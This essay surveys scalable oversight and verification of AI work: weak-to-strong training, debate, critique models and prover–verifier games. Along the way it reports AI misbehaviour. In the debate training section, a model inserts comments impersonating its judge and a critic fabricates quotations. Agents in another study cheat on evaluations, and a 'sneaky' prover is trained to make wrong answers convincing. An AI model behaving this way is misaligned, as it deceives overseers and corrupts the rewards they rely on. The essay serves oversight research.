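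The value of drawing out a model's existing knowledge also depends on what the developer lacks. Training that raises a model's success rate on a problem from one in a thousand attempts to one in two adds no facts, but for a user who reads only the first answer, it is a new ability. TTRL's improvement beyond its own first votes is a modest example. When labellers know less than the model, drawing out its knowledge can even give better results than human labels, as in the blogger task.

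Voting among a model's own answers can't supply facts or preferences that the model never learned. If the pretraining text never mentioned a new drug, for example, voting won't produce a reliable dose. That information has to come from a tool, a document, a person or another model. Weaver adds some outside information, since one of its 33 verifiers may recognise a right answer that the generator rarely produces.

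The knowledge already in the model mostly came from people as well. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) points out that ICM and similar methods search for coherent labels without supervision, but that the whole training pipeline is semi-supervised. A model that labels patient summaries this way relies on what doctors have written in textbooks, guidelines and articles. It may have learned from them that a discharge summary should mention a follow-up test. It can't have learned that one particular family doctor wants the test on the first line, but she could state that in a sentence, without labelling any summaries.

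## Supervisors who know less than the model: weak labels and debate

A family doctor can say in a sentence where she wants the blood test mentioned, but few people can tell whether one of OpenAI's 722 mathematical manuscripts is correct. As models improve, more of their work will be this hard to check. Researchers call the problem of supervising a system more capable than its supervisor *scalable oversight*. Some train the model on flawed labels and hope that it learns more than the labels contain. Others use models to help the supervisor judge, or train the model to write answers that are easier to check.

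### Weak-to-strong generalisation

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied the problem without human supervisors. At OpenAI, they let a small language model play the part of the person and a large one the part of the more capable system:

1. Fine-tune the small model on correct labels, then have it label new examples. Some of these labels will be wrong.
2. Fine-tune the large model, the "student", on the small model's labels.
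3. Fine-tune another copy of the large model on correct labels, to find out how well it could have done. This is the "ceiling".

They summarise the result as the *performance gap recovered* (PGR):

PGR = (student − weak supervisor) / (ceiling − weak supervisor)

If the small supervisor model is right 60% of the time, the ceiling is 90%, and the student reaches 75%, the PGR is 15/30, or 50%. A student that only copied its supervisor would score 60%, for a PGR of zero.

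The models came from the GPT-4 family, and the largest had used about ten million times as much computing in pretraining as the smallest.

| Task | Gap recovered by ordinary fine-tuning | What helped |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language tasks, such as judging sentiment or common sense | About half when a GPT-2-level model supervised GPT-4 | Rewarding the student's confidence raised the median from about 25% to nearly 80% for the widest gap in size |
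| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, above 40% for some pairs close in size | Passing labels up through models of intermediate size |
| Predicting preferences for ChatGPT's reward models | About 10%, almost never above 20% | Further training on unlabelled text, though a large gap remained |

A student can outperform its supervisor because pretraining has already taught it something about the task. Burns and colleagues reason that a model that can write complicated code should also have some idea of whether the code does what the user asked, so the labels only need to draw out that knowledge. The supervisor's mistakes were also hard to copy, and larger students agreed with them less often than smaller students did, even though the training rewarded agreement. The confidence method builds on this by rewarding the student for being sure of its own prediction, even where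 the label contradicts it.

The poor result on preferences is the one most relevant to replacing human judges. With the figures above, recovering 10% of the gap would take the student only from 60% to 63%. Burns and colleagues don't establish the cause. A plausible one is that a model can learn from ordinary text what a positive film review looks like, but much less about what a particular group of labellers wants from a chatbot. The students also overfitted to the weak labels. When the two models were far apart in size, accuracy often rose and then fell within the first pass through the data. Stopping at the best moment would have raised the PGR by about five percentage points, but finding that moment requires correct labels.

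Burns and colleagues point out that supervising a real superhuman model could be harder than in their experiments. Their large models were trained on a great deal of text by people who could do the tasks, but nobody has written examples of superhuman work. Human mistakes may also be easier for a model to imitate than a small model's mistakes, because the model was trained on so much human writing.

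In practice, people would supply the weak labels. Burns and colleagues trained large models on weak labels, but only for tasks where the correct labels were already known. They never used the resulting reward models to train a policy, so no policy could learn to exploit the remaining errors.

### Later results with weak supervision

Several later studies make the method look more fragile. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) trained the weak supervisor on one kind of data and had it label another, as happens when a hospital moves a model to a new ward. The students then usually drew on less of their own ability than they did without the shift. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) analyses cases where the supervisor and the unlabelled data share a bias, such as one tied to a demographic group. It offers a remedy for cases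 where the method fails, but someone still has to find out whether a bias is there.

Weak supervision also works best in fields the student already knows well, where developers have the least need for it. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) tested reinforcement learning with few examples, noisy rewards, or rewards from the model's own answers. Qwen models still learned in maths and science, where their pretraining was strong. Llama models in every field, and Qwen models on graph problems, soon stopped improving on new questions even with moderately noisy rewards.

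AI agents produced the most striking improvement. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, a Qwen model with half a billion parameters supervised one with 4 billion on a chat dataset. Two human researchers spent seven days refining four earlier methods and reached a PGR of 23%. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 97% after five more days of work, which cost about $18,000.

That would nearly close the gap, but calculating a PGR requires correct labels. The agents could test many ideas on an evaluation server to see which raised the score. A developer whose task is beyond human judgement can't calculate that score. Anthropic also reports that the agents found unexpected ways to cheat, and describes designing evaluations that agents can't overfit as the new bottleneck. According to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, the gains then vanished in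 production.

### Models that find faults for people

A developer can try to improve weak labels by giving the labeller an assistant. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) describes models trained to criticise summaries. People found flaws much more often when they could read the critiques. Larger models were better at criticising their own work, and writing critiques improved more with size than writing summaries did. A doctor would need half an hour to compare a summary with thirty pages of notes, but only seconds to check a critique's claim that page 22 contains a request for a blood test.

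A critic can also be wrong. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, note that earlier critics sometimes invented problems, and that faults are harder to find in larger models' answers. The person therefore still has to judge the summary, and now the critique as well.

### Why honesty should win a debate

In a debate, the criticized model can reply. Irving and colleagues proposed the method in 2018. Two equally capable models argue for different answers, a less informed judge picks a winner, and training rewards that model. If one debater claims that the patient summary leaves out nothing important, the other can point to the blood test on page 22, and the judge reads only that page. If the critic made the test up, the first debater can point out that the page doesn't mention one. A debater who lies gives an equally able opponent something specific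 to attack, so lying should be a losing strategy.

The same idea can extend to arguments far too long for a person to read. One debater splits a claim into ten smaller claims that together imply it. The opponent picks one to dispute, the first debater splits that one into ten, and the process repeats. After three rounds, the argument rests on 1,000 small statements, but the judge checks only the last one disputed. If the original claim is false, at least one of its ten smaller claims must be false too, so an opponent who can always find the false one will lead the judge to a false statement. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) proves that the judge needs to inspect very few bits of a debate's transcript, even for complex problems.

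But the opponent may be unable to find the false statement. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) calls this the obfuscated arguments problem and illustrates it with prime numbers. Suppose a 600-digit number is the product of two 300-digit primes, and a dishonest debater claims that it is prime. The debater splits the possible divisors up to the number's square root into ten ranges and claims that none contains a divisor. Exactly one of those claims is false. A quick test shows the opponent that the number isn't prime, but it doesn't reveal a divisor, and no known method of finding one is practical on ordinary computers. The opponent has to guess the range, with a 10% chance of being right in each round and a one in 1,000 chance of being right three rounds in a row. The judge then probably sees a true statement and sides with the dishonest debater.

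In a debate about prime numbers, the opponent could show the judge the quick test. But a long argument about a power station's safety might contain one fatal error among thousands of plausible steps, with no quick way to show the judge that it is there.

In prover–estimator debate, the opponent, called the estimator, gives a probability for each smaller claim instead of picking out the false one. In the example, it can give each range a 90% chance of containing no divisor. Across ten ranges, the remaining 10% chances add up to one expected divisor, so the estimates contradict the claim that there are none. To win, the dishonest debater must show that one of the estimates is wrong. But it can't locate the divisor either, so it has no challenge it can expect to win.

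The guarantee requires the argument to be stable, meaning that small errors in the estimates don't overturn its conclusion. It is also a theorem about idealised debaters and involves no trained models. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026), a theoretical follow-up, describes the protocol as progress on the problem. It also points out that many tasks have subjective or fuzzy descriptions, which is why people have to judge them. No protocol can make a person's final judgement correct if they have misunderstood the last small claim.

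### Judges with and without debate

Early debate experiments mostly used questions about a story that the debaters could read and the judge couldn't. Debate helped in several, but Elasky and colleagues note that the advantage shrank when the judge could also see the passage. Some of the benefit probably came from debaters quoting the relevant lines. Quoting would still help a doctor who hasn't read the chart, but it matters less for a proof, where the judge can read every line and still miss the mistake.

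Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, used no hidden text and had copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate claims about ten little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life. Each of 507 people chose between two statements before and after the exchange. The researchers arranged for about half of them to start with a false belief about the general topic. For comparison, some judges questioned a single adviser who argued for an assigned answer, right or wrong, an arrangement known as *consultancy*.

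| Judge and format | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| One person, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| One person, consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Several people with a weighted vote, debate | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 79.0% |

Debate clearly helped people revise their beliefs, but they were still wrong more than 40% of the time on questions with two options. The percentages are consistent with 53 of 92 people finishing with the right answer, and coin tosses would do at least that well about 9% of the time. Carro and colleagues also say the benefit transferred to related questions, where accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but their statistical test doesn't support this (p = 1.0). Results for model judges were mixed, and the drop for Claude Sonnet 4 could be due to chance.

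Cognitive biases can also sway people who judge debates. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), judges chose the debater whose argument exploited a bias in 121 of 196 cases (62%). Judges alluded to a bias in only 13 of 194 written explanations, and those who did chose that debater just as often. The eight judges who decided by looking for inconsistencies chose that debater only twice. This suggests that judges could be trained to look for inconsistencies, but eight judges are far too few to rely on.

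Elasky and colleagues studied debate as a way to label answers for training, the use most relevant here. One model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a visual puzzle from ARC-AGI-2, a critic could agree or disagree, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. They compared this with a version in which the proposer defended its solution without a critic. The table shows the change in macro-F1, a score that gives correct and incorrect solutions equal weight, so a judge that accepts everything scores badly.

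| Debater | Judge | Task | Gain from debate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 7.3 or 14.0, depending on the prompt |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 1.4 (not significant) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 (not significant) |

Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the two pairs where debate didn't help, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked much less for itself when it had a critic. It tended to summarise the objection as if it were evidence. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but a developer could check both conditions before relying on a critic.

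Most of the gain came from judges accepting fewer wrong solutions. Removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference, so a single critique did nearly as well as a full debate, with fewer steps. This fits poorly with the theory that the back-and-forth leads the judge to the flaw. But these debaters had no training in debate, and rebuttals might matter more against a critic that has learned to mislead.

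### Training a large model by debate

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence about training. The researchers, at Google DeepMind, trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition-style maths problems. One copy, "Alice", wrote a solution, and another, "Bob", criticised it. A smaller model that stayed fixed during training, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, then voted eight times on whether Alice's answer was right. If six votes went to Alice, she received a reward of 0.75 and Bob received 0.25. The researchers had the correct answers but used them only to measure progress.

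| Source of the reward | Best accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with Bob's critique | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

Debate closed 45% of the gap between training on the judge alone and training on an answer key (2.1 of 4.7 points). More importantly, Alice's accuracy stayed near its peak when Bob critiqued her solutions, so the choice of when to stop training mattered much less. Without a critic, she learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge, and by 60% of the way through training she did so in almost every solution. Her reward kept rising while her accuracy fell, the same over-optimisation that affects reward models.

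However, Bob did not become an honest critic. He was rewarded more whenever Alice lost, so he learned to quibble over ambiguous wording even when one version of his instructions told him to confirm correct solutions. Without a word limit, he wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, but they also leave little room to explain a subtle mistake. When the researchers weakened the judge by removing its ability to reason at length, Bob fabricated quotations from Alice's solution. Letting Alice reply nearly restored the accuracy she had reached with the normal judge.

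People supplied the problems, instructions and word limits, but none of the verdicts. This is full training of a large model, but it falls short of the case for which researchers designed debate, because every problem had one right answer and the judge was only somewhat weaker than the model it supervised. The judge could solve about 67% of the problems by itself. Kenton and colleagues expect judges to find it harder to tell sound arguments from merely plausible ones when a question has no objective answer.

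### Prover–verifier games

Another approach is to make the solution easier to check. When OpenAI researchers trained a model on primary-school maths problems and rewarded only correct answers, regardless of readability, its solutions grew long and eventually became largely unintelligible. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) reports that people with limited time made nearly twice as many errors judging these solutions as they did judging solutions from a less heavily trained model.

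Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, describe the remedy. A large model, the prover, writes solutions, and a verifier pretrained with roughly a thousandth of the computing scores how convincing they are. In its "helpful" role, the prover earns rewards for solutions that are right and convincing. In its "sneaky" role, the same model earns them for solutions that are wrong and convincing. Each round then has two steps:

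1. The verifier learns to tell right solutions from wrong ones, using answers from earlier rounds, including the sneaky ones that fooled its predecessor.
2. The prover trains in both roles against the new verifier.

In the version that worked best, any solution the verifier scores below the group's average gets a reward of −1. A helpful solution 0.4 above average gets +0.4 if it is right and −0.4 if it is wrong, and the signs reverse for the sneaky role. A helpful solution that is right but unconvincing therefore gets a lower reward than one that is wrong but mildly convincing. The −1 penalty keeps both roles writing in a style the verifier can follow, so the verifier can't tell them apart by style alone.

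With each round, the sneaky prover needed more training to fool the verifier, and its mistakes became subtler. The helpful prover became more accurate. Contractors with 45 seconds per solution also judged its work faster and more accurately as training went on, although no one had told the model what was easy to read. By the end, its solutions were as easy to check as the starting model's, and its accuracy had improved about half as much as it would have with training on answers alone.

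The researchers call the lost accuracy a *legibility tax*. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, report the original result as 60% accuracy, compared with 80% for the model trained only on answers. They avoid the loss by training a "solver" only to be right and having a separate "translator" rewrite its solution for the verifier without changing the answer. In their tests with a small Llama model, the solver got 57.0% of problems right and the translated solutions 56.9%, whereas their version of the original method reached 22.3%. They didn't test whether people found the translations easier to check, which was the purpose of the original game.

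The verifier's size also matters. Shrinking the verifier another tenfold, to one ten-thousandth of the prover's computing, made training unstable and the solutions hard to read. A verifier as large as the prover didn't become more robust from round to round, perhaps because the sneaky prover could predict its mistakes too easily. If people resemble the small verifiers, there may be a limit to how far ahead of them a model can get before this training stops helping, though Kirchner and colleagues can't rule out poorly chosen settings as the cause.

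This training used no human judgements of readability, but the game needs correct answers to determine whether each solution counts as helpful or sneaky. OpenAI used large models from the GPT-4 family on one collection of easy maths problems, and did not test whether the clearer style carried over to other subjects. If the game were used for patient summaries, a doctor would first have to decide which of the sneaky prover's summaries were wrong, and the game trains that prover to make wrong summaries look right.

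## What the cases share, and how far each is from general verification

A prover–verifier game needs somebody to say which answers are right, and so do many other methods that seem to do without people. People may supply rankings, marks, criteria, tests, worked answers or only the statement of a problem. The table compares eleven cases on the four tests of general verification. "Passed" means the verifier stayed useful under the change being tested. "New labels" means people have to write new criteria or tests before using the verifier under that change.

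| Case | What people supplied | What it became | New tasks | New fields | Stronger generators | Training pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | Rankings for 33,000 prompts | Reward model | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Failed in a simulation |
| PRM800K | 800,000 marks on steps | Process reward model | Passed on other exams | Passed on exam chemistry and physics | Not tested | Not tested |
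| DeepSeekMath-V2 | Grades for proofs, number unpublished | Proof verifier | Passed on other contests | Not tested | Passed with retraining | Passed with retraining |
| HealthBench | 48,000 criteria for 5,000 conversations | Checklists for a judge model | New labels | New labels | Not tested | Failed with a small judge |
| CoreCraft | Requests and criteria for 1,000 training tasks | Checklists for a judge model | New labels | New labels | Not tested | Passed in one run |
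| SWE-rebench | Fixes and tests for 21,336 tasks | Programmed tests | New labels | New labels | Not tested | Mixed in a similar study |
| General-Reasoner | About 230,000 answers | Model that compares answers | Passed, given an answer | Passed, given an answer | Not tested | Passed here, failed with another judge |
| Kimi K2 | Preference data and rubrics, amount unpublished | Critic of its own answers | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
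| Kwok and colleagues | A few criteria per field | Prompted judge | Passed, given criteria | Passed, given criteria | Partly passed | Tested only alongside the true reward |
| Gemini debate | Problems, instructions and word limits | Judge with a critic | Not tested | Not tested | Passed by a small margin | Passed |
| Lean | Formal statements of theorems | Proof-checking program | Passed | Unusable outside formal proof | Passed | Passed |

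Several entries are judgement calls, because few of these researchers set out to run the four tests. InstructGPT's failure is based on a later simulation by Gao and colleagues, not on OpenAI's own training run. The "partly passed" for Kwok and colleagues rests on experiments in which Gemini 2.5 Flash judged command-line work, including some by the stronger Claude Opus 4.5. Of two attempts to speed up a database query, only the good one waited five minutes for the original query to finish and compared the results. The judge's assessment mentioned this difference, but in hedged terms such as "slightly cleaner".

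Lean comes closest to a full row of passes, but it works only where somebody has translated the problem into a formal language. The learned verifiers that work in many fields get fresh human information each time. General-Reasoner's verifier receives the reference answer, and the prompt for Kwok and colleagues' judge has a blank for criteria specific to the field. The verifiers with the best results under training pressure also had help, since DeepSeek kept retraining its verifier on new proofs and the Gemini judge had a critic. No verifier in the table withstood training in an unfamiliar field using only what it had learned from earlier labels.

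### When checking is easier than doing

How much a single verifier could cover depends partly on how often checking a solution is easier than producing one. Computer scientists use the name NP for a class of problems whose solutions, roughly speaking, a computer can check quickly. Most believe that some of these problems cannot be solved quickly. But John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, points out in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* that this makes checking easier only among problems selected for being easy to check. Outside that class, checking can be harder. For example, anyone can write a program that eventually stops, but no procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether it will stop.

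A reader suggested a simpler example. Multiplying two large primes is quick, but checking that someone else's number is the product of two primes means factoring it, which can be impractically slow. In both examples, the maker could remove the difficulty by supplying evidence, such as the two primes or a program so simple that it obviously stops. The checker can then reject anything that comes without such evidence. Similarly, a developer could require a policy to cite the page of the notes that supports each sentence of a patient summary.

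Rejecting whatever is hard to check has a drawback, similar to the legibility tax in prover–verifier games. This approach is also less reliable against an adversary. One participant in the discussion argued that an adversary would look for cases that fool the checker, and that reviewing papers is easier than writing them only because reviewers don't have to catch every problem. Training rewards whatever the verifier accepts, so it applies similar pressure even without any intent to deceive.

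In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth traces much of his disagreement with Paul Christiano, who helped develop both RLHF and debate, to how easy it is to verify solutions. His best guess is that Christiano thinks it is generally easy, and that people can therefore safely hand work to AI systems, including the work of making AI safe. Wentworth thinks most of the goods in his own house have faults he would have paid to avoid had he known to look for them. He can't write down a test for which fridge best serves his long-term values. If an AI gave him a mathematical proof that one fridge was best, he couldn't tell whether the proof's assumptions about those values were right.

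This is Wentworth's reconstruction of Christiano's view, and it is stronger than the claim that checking is easier than doing. Choosing a fridge may be hard and still be far easier than building one. The weaker claim is enough to be useful for training, because a policy can improve by learning from the best of its own attempts. Replacing people altogether requires a verifier accurate enough for the job, and Wentworth's examples are good reasons to think that this is much harder. The family doctor has the same problem as Wentworth whenever she reads a summary without knowing what it leaves out.

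### Whether judging takes the same knowledge as doing

Perhaps there is no general verifier because judging a piece of work takes the same knowledge as doing it. A verifier for legal memos would then need legal knowledge, a verifier for patient summaries would need medical knowledge, and developers would have to supply that knowledge through labels, one field at a time.

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested 37 models on nine benchmarks, both as solvers and as verifiers. They measured each verifier by its *verifier gain*, which is the share of accepted answers that are right minus the share of all answers that are right. This is a form of the generation–verification gap. A verifier that accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones has a gain of 49 points when 20% of all answers are right, but only 14 points when 2% are.

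Models that solved more problems generally also judged answers more accurately. Gains were larger in maths, sudoku and logic than in general knowledge and natural science, where checking an answer takes essentially the same knowledge as producing it. The clearest support for this explanation comes from trivia. Song and colleagues found that the largest Qwen-2 model answered 41% of trivia questions correctly, and that filtering its answers by its own verdicts added less than one percentage point.

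Recognising an answer may still take less exposure to a field than recalling it. Davidson and colleagues asked GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash about share prices, basketball scores and winning lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. Where an event had little coverage, the models could neither recall the right value nor recognise it. With more coverage they could recognise it, and with still more they could also recall it.

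Sudoku fits the explanation badly. Its rules can be stated in one sentence, yet only the largest models that Song and colleagues tested gained from checking their own solutions to four-by-four puzzles. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen-2 model solved 8.8% of the puzzles, and filtering its answers with its own checks raised this to about 26%. The smaller models probably lacked the ability to apply the rules, which is a general skill rather than knowledge of a field.

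The knowledge probably doesn't have to come from labels, either. Labels on maths steps helped to choose chemistry answers, presumably because the model already knew some chemistry. *Beyond Solver Verdicts* (2026) suggests that how developers build a verifier matters too. It studies autoformalisation, the translation of ordinary language into formal logic, and covers six styles of logic absent from the verifiers' training. The table shows how often each verifier scored a right translation above a wrong one, where guessing gives 50%.

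| Verifier | Familiar material | Average over six new styles | Worst new style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward model | 76% | 54% | 51% |
| Process reward model | 76% | 69% | 56% |
| Generative verifier | 96% | 85% | 64% |

The outcome reward model did little better than guessing on the new styles. The generative verifier, which expresses its verdict through the text it would produce instead of a separate scoring layer, kept most of its accuracy without new labels. But all six styles are formal logic, and the researchers made the wrong translations by altering correct ones, so the result is far from showing that the verifier would work in law or medicine.

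If judging depends on knowledge, a verifier should work across about the same range of subjects as its base model knows, and should fail first on things nobody has written down, such as what one family doctor wants to read. New labels would then matter most for local and unpublished knowledge, and verifiers would become broader without new labels whenever base models learned more.

### Ordinary labels and unusual outputs

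Labels may also fail because they describe a policy's outputs before training, while training moves the policy towards kinds of output that no labeller has seen. The best example is the policy in the rubric experiments that ended up writing repeated headings and placeholder lists.

Such outputs do more damage than scattered mistakes because a developer can't easily correct for them. Cai and colleagues adjust a pass/fail reward r for a verifier's known error rates:

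corrected reward = (r − a) / (1 − a − b)

Here a is the share of wrong answers that the verifier accepts, and b is the share of right answers that it rejects. If both are 10%, an accepted answer counts as 1.125 and a rejected one as −0.125. Wrong answers then average 0 and right ones average 1, as they should.

However, the formula assumes that every wrong answer has the same chance of acceptance. Cai and colleagues cite judges that accepted 35% to 66.8% of wrong answers that opened with a stock phrase about solving the problem step by step. At the top of that range, a wrong answer with the phrase would earn an average corrected reward of 0.71, so a policy could learn to use the phrase instead of solving the problem. The researchers acknowledge that real errors can depend on content, and report that their corrections still worked in tests where the assumption did not hold. A developer would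 still be unwise to rely on this against a policy that has found a way to fool the judge.

This explanation predicts that a fixed verifier will get worse as training continues and that labels on the policy's new outputs will restore it. Both happened in several of the cases. But if fresh labels can fix the problem, it's a smaller obstacle to general verification than it first appears. In Ye and Benton's experiment with short stories, proxies from the second and third rounds could train a new policy from scratch without being updated again.

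Judges also fail when no policy is training against them. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) tested how well leading models check research reports and coding agents' work against detailed rubrics, and found substantial noise in their verdicts. Taking the majority of several verdicts helped, but each additional verdict helped less.

Outputs that look ordinary can also fool a verifier. Lu and colleagues found that judges were more likely to accept wrong answers from models whose solutions resembled the judges' own. Reasoning training made two generations of Qwen models more likely to accept their own wrong answers, but it also made them more useful judges of other model families' work. A developer who labels only strange outputs would miss these mistakes.

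### Experts who disagree or can't say why

A verifier trained on human judgements has trouble learning anything those judgements don't consistently reflect. If experts disagree, or use criteria they can't state, the model may never learn some of what makes work good.

Preference labels support this explanation best, since even a reward model trained on millions of pairs matched people's choices no more often than InstructGPT's labellers agreed with one another. Making the reward model larger doesn't necessarily help. Yin and colleagues trained chat policies against reward models of 3, 4 and 8 billion parameters, all trained on the same preference data. The policies trained with the two smaller reward models scored 80.3% and 81.3% on Arena-Hard, compared with 79.4% for the largest. The range of sizes is narrow, but the result is what one would expect if the labels were limiting performance.

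Random disagreement between labellers is a limited problem. If each of eleven doctors independently picks the better of two summaries 70% of the time, the majority is right 92% of the time, and a model trained on all their choices can learn the majority's view. Unstated criteria don't prevent training either, because a labeller can compare two outputs without stating any. Davidson and colleagues note that language models have preferred stronger models' outputs without being able to match them.

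The harder case is when experts want different things. A cardiologist may want a summary to list every change of dose, while a family doctor wants five lines. A compromise may suit neither, and more labels will not remove the conflict, so somebody has to decide whose judgement counts.

In some fields, nobody can judge quality in advance. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) argues that whether something is good can depend on what millions of people in a market want, and that this information doesn't exist until someone offers the thing to them. He concludes that AI developers will have to put models to work in the economy to get it. The essay is speculative, as Reed acknowledges, but the point about markets is persuasive. Experts could label a business plan "well argued" without knowing whether anyone would buy the product.

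Disagreement probably isn't the only reason fields lack a general verifier. Experts who read a proof carefully nearly always agree about it, yet prose proofs still have no reliable general verifier, as the withdrawn manuscripts from OpenAI's collection show. Agreement does seem to predict which fields are easier to verify, with proofs easier than chat and chat easier than the comedy Mercor attempted.

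### Whether laboratories have needed it

Laboratories may simply have had little reason to build a general verifier. Labels improve models and cost little compared with computing. A company that can buy the tasks it needs for spreadsheets one month and for tax returns the next may never try to build something more general.

The trade in training environments fits this account. Reed cites the environment company Mechanize, which describes an engineer spending a week building an environment to fix a single failure in a leading model. But he doesn't think the companies have a better option. If reinforcement learning generalised well, he would have expected them to show it by now. Companies keep so much of their work private that the lack of a public demonstration is only weak evidence that it doesn't.

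The strongest evidence against the explanation is the value of a better verifier. Kwok and colleagues pooled the attempts on the public leaderboard for Terminal-Bench V2, a test of command-line work, and calculated that a perfect verifier choosing among them would solve 98.9% of the tasks. Their own method reached 86.5% on a smaller set of attempts. A company that could capture much of that difference without training a new policy would be unlikely to ignore it. Companies have also tried to build broader verifiers, including Moonshot with K2's critic and, according to press reports, OpenAI with its "universal verifier".

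Buying labels may also work less well than the scores suggest. Reed notes that software project maintainers would reject almost half of the SWE-bench solutions that automatic graders accept. A laboratory that relies on the benchmark could think its labels are sufficient when its customers would disagree.

If lack of need has held back general verifiers, work on them should speed up when experts become too scarce or too slow to judge the outputs. Research mathematics has arguably reached that point, since few people can check OpenAI's manuscripts. The company formalised many of the proofs in Lean, so in this case need led to greater use of an existing specialised verifier.

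### General verification by degrees

All four explanations assume that general verification hasn't arrived, but it may be arriving gradually, with verifiers becoming somewhat broader and more reliable in each generation of models.

There is good evidence that verifiers improve with their base models. Song and colleagues measured a *relative* gap, the improvement from filtering a model's answers as a share of the improvement still possible. With suitable verification methods, this gap rose steadily as pretraining compute increased. DeepSeek's verifier eventually needed no human graders. People also seem to supply less judgement for each new field. PRM800K took 800,000 human labels in 2023, whereas Kwok and colleagues wrote a few criteria in 2026. The two aren't directly comparable, because Kwok and colleagues' judge mostly chose among finished attempts, and its base model had already learned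 from a lot of human judgement.

Lu and colleagues found that newer reasoning models gained almost nothing from judging their own answers. They suggest that these models already check their work while solving a problem. They found phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of Qwen3's outputs and 73% of DeepSeek's, compared with 1% to 2% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. If so, verification has improved but now happens before the answer is finished. The strong models were also the most useful judges of other model families' answers, so two laboratories' models might check each other's answers better than their own.

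But models can't improve indefinitely by relying on their own verdicts. When Song and colleagues repeatedly trained models on their own filtered answers, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, as quickly in large models as in small ones. The answers also became less varied, possibly because the models couldn't recognise rare correct answers. Further progress would need information from an outside source, such as a tool, a different model or a person.

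People may also verify better with a model's help, as OpenAI's experiments with critiques suggested. The alignment researcher Jan Leike argues the same about finding bugs in code in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*. One participant in the discussion of Wentworth's post argued similarly from a programming contest where entrants hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code. He said laypeople could fairly quickly recognise the attacks he had looked at once somebody pointed them out.

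Another participant objected that this doesn't establish when code has no problems left. A model can report a flaw, wait for the fix and report another, but a report of no flaws is only as trustworthy as the model's ability to find them. Flaws can go unnoticed even when nobody is hiding them. Mathematicians accepted Alfred Kempe's proof of the four-colour theorem for eleven years before Percy Heawood published the flaw in 1890.

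The objection is serious for a hospital, which needs to know that a particular summary is safe, but less so for training. A verifier can be useful in training without certifying that any output is perfect, provided it keeps ranking better outputs above worse ones as the policy changes. If general verification is arriving gradually, each generation of verifiers should need fewer new labels to do that. DeepSeek achieved this for contest proofs, but seven of the eleven cases in the table have no published result on stronger generators, so it's hard to tell how far the trend extends.
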